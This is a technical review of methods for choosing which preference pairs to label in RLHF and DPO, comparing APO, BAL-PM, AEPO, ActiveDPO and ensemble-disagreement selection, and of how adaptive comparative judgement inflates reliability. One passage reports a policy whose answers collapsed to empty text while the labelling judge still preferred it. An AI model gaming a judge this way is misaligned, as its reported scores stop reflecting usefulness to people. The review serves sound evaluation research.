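Most developers draw prompts at random, which can miss a rare but important kind. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, construct an example with two answers per prompt. If there are a million prompts, the better answer differs from the other by (1, 0) in two features for all but one of them. For the remaining prompt, the difference is (−0.5, 0.87). The true weights give both kinds of prompt the same reward gap, about 13.8.

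With 10,000 labels on random prompts, there is at least a 98% chance that none is for the odd prompt and all favour the better answer. The best-fitting weights then depend only on the first feature, and the learner ranks the odd prompt's answers in the wrong order. Das and colleagues count this as a serious failure because they measure success on the worst prompt, although the loss would be negligible if averaged over all million prompts.

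Their method, Active Preference Optimization (APO), scores each pair by the uncertainty of its estimated reward gap:

√(δᵀH⁻¹δ), where H = λI + Σ p(1 − p) δδᵀ

The sum runs over the pairs labelled so far. APO finds the highest-scoring pair for each prompt, then selects the highest-scoring of these pairs for labelling. In the example, it selects the odd prompt by its second label, and one expected verdict on each kind of prompt is enough to recover the true weights.

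Das and colleagues prove that APO's shortfall on the worst prompt shrinks as 1/√T, where T is the number of labels, ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound also grows with √κ, where κ is the largest possible value of 1/(p(1 − p)). In the example, κ is at least a million, so the bound is too loose to be useful at 10,000 labels, even though the method works.

The experiments used a simpler version that labels in batches and leaves p(1 − p) out of H. The test on IMDb film reviews had 5,000 available pairs, with labels from a sentiment classifier. A reward model trained on the 5% of pairs that APO chose was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. On Anthropic-HH, the policy trained with APO beat the one trained with random selection 60% to 40%. But to show the value of careful selection, the team had built that training pool so that 4,500 of its 8,000 pairs were close and only 1,000 were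 easy.

APO did less well in the tests by Vu and colleagues, which used separate labels for several objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. On the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model reached an average reward of 9.37 with random selection and 8.61 with APO. On UltraFeedback, the scores were 79.69 with random selection and 79.80 with APO, a difference well within the variation between evaluation runs. The comparison puts APO at somewhat of a disadvantage because APO labels each chosen pair on every objective, so with four objectives, 300 labels cover only 75 pairs.

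Vu and colleagues' method chooses a pair and an objective together. It multiplies the novelty of the pair's gradient by |q − p|, the difference between the policy's predicted win probability and a separate estimate of what the labeler would choose. It scored 10.72 on PKU-SafeRLHF and 80.01 on UltraFeedback. The method rescales every gradient to the same length, so the novelty factor doesn't reflect how little two near-duplicate responses differ. It can still avoid such pairs because both predictions should be close to 50%, which makes |q − p| small. ActiveDPO also rescales gradients but has no |q − p| factor, and it scored below random selection on both datasets.

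### Spreading labels over different prompts

Uncertainty alone can send many labels to the same few prompts. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, address this with BAL-PM, which chooses the pair with the highest value of

disagreement + weight × prompt novelty

Disagreement is the information that the label should provide about the reward model, estimated from an ensemble. Prompt novelty is

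log D(x) − ψ(m + 1)/d

D(x) is twice the distance from prompt x to its k-th nearest neighbour among all the prompts, m is the number of already chosen prompts within a distance D(x)/2 of x, and d is the dimension of the prompt embeddings. The digamma function ψ grows roughly like a logarithm. BAL-PM therefore favours prompts in sparse regions and avoids regions where it has already collected labels.

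This experiment used real human labels on summaries of Reddit posts. The pool had 92,858 pairs but only about 14,000 distinct prompts. BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to predict held-out preferences equally well, and 68% fewer on a separate set of news articles. The saving on Reddit was similar when Melo and colleagues replaced the 7-billion-parameter base model with models of 70 and 140 billion parameters. Selecting by disagreement alone did no better than random selection on Reddit. Only about 70% of the prompts in the batches it selected were distinct, while BAL-PM's batches contained almost no repeats until new prompts ran low.

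This pool had more than six pairs per prompt, so BAL-PM had unusually many repeated prompts to avoid. A developer with one pair per prompt would probably save fewer labels. Melo and colleagues also measured only how well the reward model predicted preferences, without training a policy. They warn that BAL-PM may favour nonsensical prompts, which can also look novel.

### Many labels on one prompt, or a few on many

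Jinnai and Honda (2024), in *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, tested how many answers people should judge for each prompt. A common approach, West-of-N, scores N answers and trains on the best and worst. Their alternative, AEPO, generates up to 128 answers but pays to judge only two. It picks the pair with the highest value of

typicality of A + typicality of B − λ × similarity of A and B

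An answer's typicality, its average similarity in meaning to the other answers, serves as a stand-in for quality. The table shows results for DPO on AlpacaFarm, a set of general requests, with the same number of labels in every row. One reward model supplied the labels, and another compared the trained model with the original.

| Prompts used | Answers judged per prompt | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
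| All | 2 at random | 57.1% |
| Half | 4 at random | 58.2% |
| A quarter | 8 at random | 58.0% |
| 1 in 64 | 128 at random | 52.9% |
| All | 2 chosen by AEPO, λ = 0 | 55.3% |
| All | 2 chosen by AEPO, λ = 1 | 60.3% |

Judging four or eight answers per prompt did no harm, but using only one in 64 of the prompts lost much of the gain. The best number of answers varied with the task, and West-of-N with eight answers worked well on Anthropic's helpfulness data. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) also favours covering more prompts when every sampled answer uses the same share of the budget, though its theory concerns computing budgets rather than labelling budgets.

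AEPO did worse than random selection at λ = 0, where it picks the two most typical answers, which are likely to be near-duplicates. Even with a larger λ, it still favors answers that resemble the rest. If a policy has converged on a popular misconception, the correct answer would score badly on typicality.

### Batches and repeat labels

Updating the selection rule after every label would use the latest information, but annotators would spend much of their time waiting. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a team of fewer than 20 annotators labelled 2,000–3,000 pairs a week, at $0.10 to $0.70 each. At that rate, 10,000 labels take about a month and cost $1,000–$7,000. Zhao and Jun simulated batches of 50, which such a team would finish in less than an hour. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) updated its model every 200 labels.

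Selecting pairs also takes time. Oh and colleagues found that each cycle of labelling and training took about 20 times as long with their method as with random selection. A practical batch is large enough to keep people busy while the computer prepares the next one, even though the computer then can't use the labels still being collected.

Larger batches increase the risk of redundancy. Suppose H is the identity matrix, two pairs have the feature difference (2, 0), and a third has (0, 1.5). Their squared scores are 4, 4 and 2.25. If the developer takes the top two at once, as the batch version of APO does, both labels go to pairs with the same feature difference. If the developer instead chooses one pair at a time and adds its δδᵀ to H, as in the greedy batch design described earlier, the duplicate's squared score falls to 0.8, so the third pair comes next. Vu and colleagues' method does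 something similar.

Asking several people about the same pair is another form of redundancy. Let x = p(1 − p) δᵀΣδ, as in the earlier formula for the reduction in entropy. Two labels on one pair reduce the learner's entropy by about ½ log(1 + 2x), while one label on each of two unrelated pairs with the same x reduces it by log(1 + x). At x = 1, the reductions are 0.55 and 0.69. At x = 0.01, they are almost equal because the first label barely reduces the uncertainty.

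The available experiments also support labelling new items, although they concern emotion labels. In *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), spreading labels evenly beat concentrating them on fewer items at all 15 budgets tested. On one dataset, the first additional label improved predictions of the remaining raters' votes by 0.583 nats (a unit of information), and the second by 0.221.

Labelling some pairs more than once is still worthwhile because it shows how noisy the labels are. Labelling 250 pairs a second time would use 2.5% of a 10,000-label budget and estimate the agreement rate to within about 6 percentage points. MultiPref, a dataset described in *ResponseRank* (2025), has labels from four raters for each of its 10,461 pairs. A developer who has several labels for a pair should train on all of them instead of the majority choice, since a 4–0 vote suggests a larger reward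 gap than a 3–1 vote.

### When to drop a prompt

One possible rule is to drop prompts with low preference variance. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) sample five answers to a prompt, use an existing reward model to predict the win probability for every pair, and calculate the variance of those probabilities. The variance ranges from 0, when every pair looks tied, to 0.25. They prove that the size of a prompt's DPO gradient is at most proportional to the cube root of the variance calculated from the policy's own implied rewards. Taken literally, this bound would make the first DPO update zero, because the implied win probabilities all start at 50%, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

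In those experiments, training Llama-3.1-8B on the half of UltraFeedback's prompts with the highest variance gave a length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate of 36.2%, compared with 34.9% for a random half. In another test, training on the top 10% of prompts gave 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for the full dataset. The paper describes the labels in that test as human, but UltraFeedback's labels come from an AI model.

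A prompt with low variance may still need labels. If one answer is clearer and the other warmer, the reward model may predict a tie because it hasn't learned how people weigh clarity against warmth. A safer rule than dropping every low-variance prompt is to apply the earlier test for retiring pairs to whole prompts. The developer samples a set of answers, such as 16, discards those that repeat another's content, and skips the prompt if, for each pair of remaining answers, the confidence interval for the reward gap lies within the chosen tolerance. The prompt needs another check in the next round, because the policy and the reward estimates will have changed.

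A prompt can pass this test only because the policy never produces a better answer. To find such prompts, the developer can compare the policy's answers with outside answers, as Sun and colleagues suggest, on a random sample of the skipped prompts. If the outside answers often win, those prompts need new candidate answers before more labels. The sample can also reveal preferences that the reward model's features miss and that its confidence intervals would not reflect.

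## Does selecting pairs beat picking them at random?

Selecting pairs sometimes beats picking them at random, but experiments disagree, and the largest reported reduction in labels comes only partly from selection. Two papers from 2026 seem to conflict, though they tested different selection rules against different baselines. Asghari and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match a conventional pipeline trained on 200,000. Oh and colleagues found no consistent benefit from selecting pairs.

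### Disagreement as a selection score

The Google DeepMind rule selects pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees. Christiano, Leike and colleagues used an early version in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), where they trained simulated robots and game-playing programs from people's comparisons of short video clips. They fitted several reward models, each to a different random resample of the labels, and had people judge the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most.

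A short calculation shows what this score favours. Suppose the ensemble's estimates of a reward gap have a small standard deviation s, and p is the average win probability. Then

variance of the predicted win probability ≈ [p(1 − p)]² s²

expected information from the label ≈ ½ p(1 − p) s²

Variance and expected information are both zero for exact copies. Variance falls faster as the verdict becomes predictable, because it contains the square of p(1 − p). To score as high as a tied pair, a pair with a gap of 2.4 must have a standard deviation 3.3 times as large under the variance rule, but only 1.8 times as large under expected information. Ensemble disagreement therefore tends to favour close contests while avoiding near-duplicates.

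Christiano and colleagues compared selecting pairs by disagreement with selecting them at random. They used 700 synthetic labels for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game, and the labels always favoured the clip with the higher true reward. Selecting by disagreement made the results worse on some tasks. Collecting all the labels at the start of training also did poorly. In Pong, it sometimes produced a program that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so its rallies went on indefinitely. Collecting labels throughout training improved results more reliably than choosing pairs by disagreement.

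Selecting pairs helped more in later experiments on simulated control, though the gains varied. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), selecting pairs by disagreement beat random selection on a simulated running robot, and the advantage was larger with 50 initial labels than with 25 or 100. The paper's explanation is that 25 labels are too few to train a useful ensemble, while 100 random labels already give a good reward model. *LEMUR* (2026) reports only a modest gain from using entropy to select from ten times as many candidates as were needed.

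### How much of the tenfold saving comes from selection?

Asghari and colleagues started with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and compared four ways of collecting labels.

| Method | When the policy supplying answers changes | How the method chooses a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Never | Two random draws |
| Periodic | Every 25,600 labels | Two random draws |
| Online | Every 64 labels | Two answers at random from 16 |
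| Information-directed | Every 64 labels | The pair out of 120 with the most disagreement |

The information-directed method's tenfold saving is relative to the offline method, so it combines the effects of online training and selection. Comparing the information-directed method with the online one comes much closer to isolating the effect of selection. The information-directed method also has a larger network on top of its reward model, but the team found that enlarging this network did not help the other methods.

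The paper doesn't give a separate ratio for the labels that selection saved. The Weekly Salt's newsletter review, *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, reports that in the win-rate curves, periodic retraining and online training with random pairs both helped but didn't close the gap. Selection therefore seems to have contributed something, but a developer who already trains online shouldn't expect it to cut the number of labels tenfold.

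The ensemble had 100 members, each the sum of two small networks. One network has fixed random weights, so it gives answers arbitrary scores. The other is trained on labels to correct those scores. After training, the members give similar scores to the kinds of answers that the labels cover, but their scores for unfamiliar answers still differ arbitrarily. All the members share the main reward model's representation of the text, so the ensemble adds less than 5% to the number of parameters.

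Earlier online training methods improved for a while and then got much worse. The policy update uses each pair in both orders, with signals of p − ½ and ½ − p, where p is the predicted win probability, so the signals add up to zero. Asghari and colleagues added a small positive number ε to each signal, so that they add up to 2ε and slightly favour both answers. This "affirmative nudge" prevented the decline without a lower learning rate. The random-pair online baseline also used it, so it does not contribute to the measured gain from selection.

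Earlier work by some of the same researchers gives separate evidence for selection. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) reached high performance with far fewer labels by using double Thompson sampling and a similar model of uncertainty. They updated only the reward model, so the saving could not have come from improvements to the language model between batches.

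### The thousandfold projection and the simulated labeler

Asghari and colleagues also project a 1,000-fold gain, with a million labels doing the work of a billion offline ones. This is an extrapolation. They fitted the curve

win rate = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b)

to the results of each method, where n is the number of labels and a and b are fitted constants. To get from a tenfold gain at 20,000 labels to a 1,000-fold gain at a million, b must be about 2.2 times as large for the information-directed method as for the offline one. If the ratio were 2, the projected gain would be 500-fold. The offline curve would also have to hold for 5,000 times as many labels as the 200,000 in the experiment.

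A simulator, rather than people, labelled every pair. It scored both answers with a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had trained on human feedback, then converted the scores to a Bradley-Terry probability and used that to pick the preferred answer at random. The learner assumed the same formula, so its noise assumption was exactly right, which it might not be for human judgments. The simulator also judged the final comparison with the starting model on 1,000 new prompts, so learning the simulator's peculiarities faster would also have raised a method's score.

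### A rule that looks for confident mistakes

The rule that Oh and colleagues tested comes from *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024), an early study of selection for DPO. An entropy step favours prompts on which the policy spreads its probability over many answers, and a second step favours pairs with a large implied reward gap. Muldrew and colleagues hoped to find pairs for which the policy's ranking was confident but wrong.

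The experiments used models with about 800 million parameters to complete film reviews and summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 supplied the labels and judged the results. The table compares random selection with the large-gap step alone, averaged over nine runs. Win rates are against the initial model for reviews and against human-written summaries for Reddit.

| Labels | Reviews, random | Reviews, largest gap | Summaries, random | Summaries, largest gap |
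|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 67% | 68% | 51% | 52% |
| 256 | 76% | 82% | 55% | 56% |
| 384 | – | – | 55% | 58% |
| 512 | 84% | 87% | 56% | 60% |
| 768 | 88% | 90% | – | – |

The first batch showed almost no difference between selected and random pairs, because every implied gap is zero before training. After that, the advantage of selecting pairs shrank on reviews and grew on summaries. Adding the entropy step helped with the larger batches of reviews but not consistently on summaries.

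Confident mistakes produce large DPO updates, but the rule also finds many pairs that the policy ranks correctly. With an implied gap of 2, an update has a weight of 0.88 if the label contradicts the policy and 0.12 if it agrees. A pair with no implied gap always has a weight of 0.5, so the large-gap pair has a higher average weight only if the policy is wrong about such pairs more than half the time. The rule may have helped partly because answers with very different implied rewards are unlikely to be near-duplicates.

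Yang and colleagues found that small implied gaps worked best and large ones worst, so the success of Muldrew and colleagues' "preference certainty" rule depends on the setting. That rule chooses the most certain pairs, but *CoAct* (2026) describes it as choosing the least certain ones. A result for a baseline with that name might therefore be about either version.

### Where random selection held its own

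Oh and colleagues applied the entropy and large-gap rule to newer models. They trained Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2B on prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness and helpfulness data and from UltraFeedback, and Qwen2.5-7B only on UltraFeedback. The labels came from three reward models of differing quality and from three sizes of GPT-5. They ran each setting three times, sampling fresh answers from the policy throughout DPO.

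Counting the average win rates in their results gives the following tally:

| Prompts | Combinations of model and judge | Random had the higher win rate | Selection had the higher win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Helpfulness | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| UltraFeedback | 9 | 6 | 3 |

Picking pairs at random beat the selection rule in all six comparisons with GPT-5 judges. On harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B had an 85% win rate against the starting model when trained on random pairs, and 66% when trained on selected pairs. When the full GPT-5 labelled UltraFeedback answers, the win rates were 55% and 49%, so training on the selected pairs did not improve the policy.

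Selection did help in one group of experiments, on harmlessness. Some policies learned to score well with the judge while losing general abilities, and this happened more often with random pairs. With Beaver, a safety reward model, Gemma-2B's accuracy on seven standard benchmarks changed by −9.55 ± 15.90 percentage points with random pairs and +0.06 ± 0.36 with selected pairs. The random-pair result is consistent with one run losing about 28 points and two barely changing.

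In one extreme collapse with the same model and judge, the average answer was initially 206 characters long, but by step 500 all 16 sampled answers were empty. The judge still preferred the trained model more than 70% of the time. A win rate from the labelling judge can therefore rise while the policy becomes useless, which is a problem for any comparison of selection rules that reports only that win rate.

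It isn't clear that selecting pairs prevents large accuracy losses. On UltraFeedback with the DeBERTa reward model, selected pairs lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy by 9.4 points on average, while random pairs raised it by 1.1. Across all 27 combinations, the average loss exceeded 9 points in six cases with random pairs and three with selected pairs. With only three runs per case, one unlucky run can produce a loss that large.

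The selection rule's weak results are a better reason to avoid it than its running time, which is about 20 times that of random selection (181 seconds per cycle instead of 9 on one H200 processor). The extra time matters when a reward model supplies labels almost for free, but much less when people supply them. Even if the processor cost $10 an hour, the extra time would add about $0.48 per cycle, which is within the range the Skywork team paid for a single label.

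### A gradient-based score for DPO

The rule in Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, looks for pairs that would teach the policy something new. Let g be the difference between the gradients of the two answers' implied rewards. The score is

√(gᵀV⁻¹g), where V = Σ ggᵀ over the pairs already chosen

in which V also includes a small constant term in the theory. This is APO's uncertainty score with the policy's own gradients in place of fixed features. Lin and colleagues update V after each choice, as in the greedy batch design described earlier.

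A full gradient is as large as the model, so Lin and colleagues compute gradients only for a small set of added parameters and compress each one to 8,192 numbers by random projection. They also rescale the gradients to the same length, because their size depends on how long the answers are. The supporting theorem uses this kind of score to bound the error in a reward gap, but it applies to very wide, fully connected networks. They acknowledge that part of the argument is still unproved for the transformers used in language models.

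In each round of the experiments, the policy wrote three answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the rule chose 50 of the 3,000 pairs. Reward models trained on human preferences supplied the labels and scored the final answers. Lin and colleagues used Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B for Reddit summaries and long answers to questions. They report higher rewards with the rule than with random selection, APO or Muldrew and colleagues' method, although in one case the methods' rewards were nearly equal by the last round.

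Muldrew and colleagues' method did well on Gemma but worse than random on Llama-2. Lin and colleagues suggest that pairs with large implied gaps expose the policy's errors early in training, when it ranks answers poorly, but later are mostly pairs it already ranks correctly. This explanation agrees with the update-weight calculation above, and it suggests that selecting pairs by implied gap should become less useful during training even if the answers do not become more similar.

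Another experiment suggests why a selection rule might work for one model and fail for another. The team fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-2B on different data, then trained both on each of three preference datasets. The dataset that gave the best result for the second copy gave the worst for the first. A developer who reuses pairs selected for another model may therefore lose some of the benefit of selection.

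ActiveDPO did not show the same advantage in tests by Vu and colleagues, where it did worse than random selection on both datasets. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, APO was also at a disadvantage because it chose among old answers while the other methods generated new ones.

### Why do the results conflict?

The main language-model experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Selection score | What the labels train | Model size | Source of labels | Result against random pairs |
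|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asghari and colleagues | Ensemble disagreement | Reward model, which then trains the policy | 9 billion | Simulator based on Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better |
| Oh and colleagues | Entropy, then large implied gap | Policy, by DPO | 1.7–7 billion | Reward models and GPT-5 | No consistent gain |
| Lin and colleagues | Uncertainty from gradients | Policy, by DPO | 2–7 billion | Reward models | Better |
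| Muldrew and colleagues | Large implied gap, with or without entropy | Policy, by DPO | About 0.8 billion | GPT-4 | Usually better |

The selection score is the best-supported explanation. Lin and colleagues changed the score while keeping the DPO training and labelling the same, and on Llama-2 one score beat random selection while another lost to it. An implied gap measures how strongly the policy ranks one answer above another, but not how much evidence supports that ranking. Entropy adds up the uncertainty of every token, so it can also favour prompts whose answers are long or vary in wording but not in content. Oh and colleagues tested only this one kind of rule, so their results are weak evidence against disagreement or gradient scores.

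Training a separate reward model could also make selection more useful. In the online system of Asghari and colleagues, each batch of 64 new labels improves a reward model, which then supplies training signals for 512 ordered pairs of answers, most of them unlabelled. DPO trains only on the labelled pair, so a pair that is informative about people's preferences may still be a poor training example. When Asghari and colleagues updated the policy without a reward model, their best result was somewhat better than offline training but much worse than the online method.

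A small experiment in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* also favours selection for reward models. It estimated uncertainty in the last layer of a 70-million-parameter model and used another reward model as the labeler. With 1,400 labels, selection predicted 60% of verdicts correctly, compared with 56% for random pairs. With 3,500 labels, selection's best setting reached 64% and random pairs 55%, but that comparison was run only once, and the random-pair model was less accurate than it had been with 1,400 labels.

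The type of learner can't fully explain the mixed results. Lin and colleagues found gains from selecting pairs with DPO, as did Muldrew and colleagues. Melikidze and colleagues found that random pairs did well for reward modelling and that selection mattered more for DPO.

Model size alone doesn't explain why these studies' results differ. Oh and colleagues attribute their result to strong pretraining, which they think leaves little for selection to improve, and Lin and colleagues note that selection methods tend to perform more alike on larger models. But the Gemma model in the Google DeepMind experiment was larger than any that Oh and colleagues tested, and Melo and colleagues' savings on Reddit summaries persisted with much larger base models. Oh and colleagues leave open what would happen with policies of 70 billion parameters or more.

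It is harder to tell how the source of the labels affects the result. Muldrew and colleagues got gains from selection with GPT-4 as the labeler, while Oh and colleagues got losses with GPT-5, so using a language model as the judge doesn't alone determine whether selection helps. Random verdicts from a Bradley-Terry simulator could favour methods that model uncertainty, but none of these studies tested the same selection rule with both random and consistent verdicts.

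### What human labels add

Most of the evidence from human labels comes from fixed collections of pairs. In these tests, BAL-PM and Zhao and Jun's greedy rule both beat random selection, which is encouraging for reward models. But neither experiment had people judge new answers as the policy changed, and a developer whose policy is narrowing has to choose pairs during that change.

Christiano and colleagues collected labels from people during training, but they used synthetic labels for the comparison with random pairs. On the robot tasks, human labels usually ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient. On many of the Atari games, they did about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. The researchers suggested human error, inconsistency between contractors and uneven labelling rates as possible reasons. These problems could matter for the comparison, because an adaptive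 rule has to work despite them, and a simulator that answers instantly on a single scale doesn't test whether it can.

### Does selection help more as answers converge?

None of these experiments measured both the gain from selection and how varied the policy's answers were. Muldrew and colleagues' win rates by number of labels are an imperfect substitute, because the policy also improves as labels accumulate, and the results on their two tasks moved in opposite directions.

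The table shows what might happen in the earlier example of three answers with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. It gives the chance that the labeler sees different answers to a prompt, assuming a rule can always find two different answers if the pool contains them.

| β | Random pair | Best pair from 3 answers | Best pair from 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 89% | Almost 100% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 82% | Almost 100% |
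| 0.1 | 2% | 3% | 15% |
| 0.05 | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.1% |

As the policy narrows, selecting a pair can become more likely than random choice to yield a real comparison, by a factor of up to half the number of answers in the pool. That limit is eightfold with 16 answers and 1.5-fold with three. Pool size could therefore explain some of the differences between studies, although a rule that can skip prompts, such as Lin and colleagues', may find useful pairs on other prompts.

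As outputs converge, the relative advantage of selecting pairs over picking them at random grows, but the practical benefit eventually disappears. At β = 0.05, a developer who buys one label for each of 10,000 prompts would expect about 11 useful comparisons with selection and one with random picking. At that point, the developer needs to skip prompts or find new sources of answers.

To test this directly, a developer could save the policy at several stages of training. At each stage, people would label equal numbers of selected and random pairs from the same pool, and the developer would train a separate copy of the policy on each set. Recording the number of distinct answers in each pool would show whether selection becomes more useful as the policy's answers become less varied, and when selection is no longer enough.

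## Does adaptive selection distort the estimates it produces?

Adaptive selection can save labels but leave a developer too confident in the results. When earlier verdicts determine the next pairs, a lucky verdict changes both the current estimate and the evidence collected afterward. The clearest measurements of this effect come from schools, where examiners have used adaptive selection to rank students' work. In one experiment, it made essay scores about three times as spread out as they should have been, though it seems to have harmed their ranking much less.

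### How examiners rank work by comparing it

In comparative judgement, examiners read two pieces of work and pick the better one. A Bradley-Terry model then turns their choices into a score for each piece. With random pairs, reliable scores take many comparisons. *The Accuracy and Efficiency of a Reference-Based Adaptive Selection Algorithm* (Verhavert, Furlong and Bouwer, 2022) cites a meta-analysis in which reaching a reliability of 0.70 took at least 14 comparisons per piece and reaching 0.90 took 37.

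Adaptive comparative judgement tries to reduce this number by pairing work of similar quality. Kimbell (2021), in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, describes the first full trial, which Kimbell's own group at Goldsmiths, University of London, ran in 2009. In the trial, 28 judges compared 357 design portfolios. The software worked in rounds:

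1. In the first round, it paired portfolios at random.
2. In the next three rounds, it paired portfolios that had the same number of wins, as in a Swiss chess tournament.
3. From then on, it estimated every portfolio's score from the verdicts so far and paired portfolios whose scores differed by about 0.67, which gives the stronger one odds of 2 to 1.
4. It updated the scores after each round and stopped after 17 rounds, when they met a preset standard.

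Because each portfolio has its own score, a contest with 2-to-1 odds provides 89% as much information as an evenly matched one and is easier to judge.

The usual measure of success is a coefficient called scale separation reliability:

(observed variance − mean squared error) / observed variance

The observed variance is the variance of the estimated scores, and the mean squared error is the average of their squared standard errors. A coefficient near 1 means errors account for little of the spread in the scores. In the Goldsmiths trial, the scores had a standard deviation of almost 3 and a typical standard error of 0.67, giving a coefficient of 0.95. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, reported 0.97 for 564 geography essays. Advocates of the method argued that it was often more reliable than conventional marking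 and needed fewer comparisons than random pairing.

### How a lucky essay keeps its high score

The coefficient can be trusted only if the spread and the standard errors are accurate. Adaptive pairing can make the spread too large, because the first adaptive pairs depend heavily on a few early verdicts. For example, a weak essay can win several early comparisons if it happens to be paired with other weak essays (De Vrindt, Van den Noortgate and Debeer, 2022, *Text Mining to Alleviate the Cold-Start Problem of Adaptive Comparative Judgments*).

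Suppose all the essays are equally good, so every comparison is a coin toss. About one essay in five will still win at least four of its first five comparisons. Take an essay that wins exactly four, against opponents with an average score of 0. Its estimated score is log(4/1), or 1.39. It then wins five of its next ten comparisons.

| Next ten opponents | Total wins out of 15 | Estimated score | Standard error |
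|---|---|---|---|
| Random, with scores near 0 | 9 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Adaptive, with scores near 1.39 | 9 | 1.39 | 0.55 |

When an essay with a score of 1.39 wins only half its comparisons against random opponents, its score falls back towards 0. If the opponents are highly rated, its score doesn't move, because the model predicts that it will win half the time. But those opponents are no better than the other essays, and luck raised their scores too.

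The software re-estimates all the scores together, but that helps little. Once the lucky essays are compared mostly with one another, new verdicts provide hardly any information about whether the whole group is overrated. Some lucky essays then win again by chance and their scores rise further, while some unlucky ones lose again and their scores fall further, which widens the spread of scores.

The standard errors don't reflect this distortion. The usual formula sums p(1 − p) over an essay's comparisons and treats its opponents' scores as known. In the example, the adaptive estimate is 2.5 standard errors too high. If equally good essays received scores with a standard deviation of 1.4 and standard errors of 0.55, the reliability coefficient would be 0.85, even though none of the variation in scores would reflect quality.

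Simulations confirm that adaptive selection can inflate reliability coefficients. In *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, Bramley and Wheadon (2015) obtained coefficients above 0.8 from random data. De Vrindt and colleagues report that in less extreme simulations by Bramley, a coefficient of 0.95 could accompany a true reliability of only 0.70. This inflation is especially harmful if examiners stop when the coefficient reaches a target, because they will stop too soon.

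### The same essays with and without adaptive pairing

Bramley and Vitello then tested the effect with experienced examiners and 150 English essays from the GCSE, an exam that pupils in England take at 16. One group judged adaptively chosen pairs, and another judged random pairs of the same essays. The first group also compared nearly every possible pair among 20 of the essays. Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, reanalysed the verdicts. Benton and Gallacher (2018), in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, checked how well the scores predicted the same students' marks on other work.

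| | Adaptive pairs | Random pairs | All verdicts combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons per essay | 14.4 | 13.3 | 31.3 |
| Standard deviation of the scores | 4.65 | 1.77 | 1.52 |
| Reliability coefficient | 0.97 | 0.72 | – |
| Correlation with English language coursework | 0.51 | 0.57 | – |
| Correlation with English literature marks | 0.58 | 0.61 | – |

Adaptive pairing roughly tripled the spread of the estimates relative to the combined data. When Bramley and Vitello used the all-play-all verdicts to shrink the adaptive scale to a more realistic width, its reliability coefficient fell from 0.97 to 0.84. Shrinking the scale to about 43% of its original width would produce this drop, because error would then account for 16% of the variance instead of 3%.

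The correlations are further evidence that the extra reliability wasn't real. Other things being equal, a score's correlation with an outside measure grows with the square root of its reliability. The rise in reliability from 0.72 to 0.97 should therefore have raised the first correlation from 0.57 to about 0.66, but the adaptive scores reached only 0.51. This doesn't show that adaptive pairing produced a worse ranking, because each correlation has a standard error of roughly 0.06 with about 125 students, and the two sets of scores came from different examiners. But it is unlikely that adaptive pairing produced a much better ranking, given these results.

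Another check is to have two teams rank the same work independently. Kimbell reports that Digital Assess, the software's developer, did this with International Baccalaureate essays. The coefficient was 0.95, and the two teams' results should have had about the same correlation if the coefficient was right and both teams valued the same qualities. The correlation was only 0.64. In two studies of mathematics work that used the same software, however, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.87, close to the coefficients of about 0.9. The distortion therefore varies between assessments.

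An inflated coefficient may have causes other than adaptive pairing. According to *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2022), the coefficient can be too high when raters disagree about what makes work good, and perhaps when the true variance of the scores is below 1. Both conditions could apply to answers from a narrow policy.

### Why the right likelihood can still give biased estimates

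It might seem that the Bradley-Terry formula needs a correction for the way in which the developer chose the pairs. It doesn't. Write e_t for the t-th pair and h_t for its label. The probability of all the pairs and labels is the product, over t, of

P(e_t | earlier pairs and labels) × P(h_t | e_t, rewards)

The first factor describes the selection rule, which uses the earlier labels but not the true rewards. This factor is therefore the same whatever the rewards are, so it doesn't affect which rewards make the data most probable. Hamilton and Tawn use this argument to show that a given set of verdicts leads to the same estimates whether the pairs were chosen randomly or adaptively.

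For the same reason, a Bayesian posterior, which combines the likelihood with prior beliefs, needs no correction. This argument assumes that the preference model is correct and that the choice of pairs depends on the rewards only through recorded labels. It would fail, for example, if labelers skipped pairs they found difficult.

Adaptive selection changes how often each set of verdicts occurs. Suppose two answers are equally good, so each wins half the time, and the developer estimates the first answer's win rate as its wins divided by the number of labels.

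| When the developer collects labels | Average estimate of the win rate |
|---|---|
| Always two labels | 0.50 |
| Until the first win | 0.69 |
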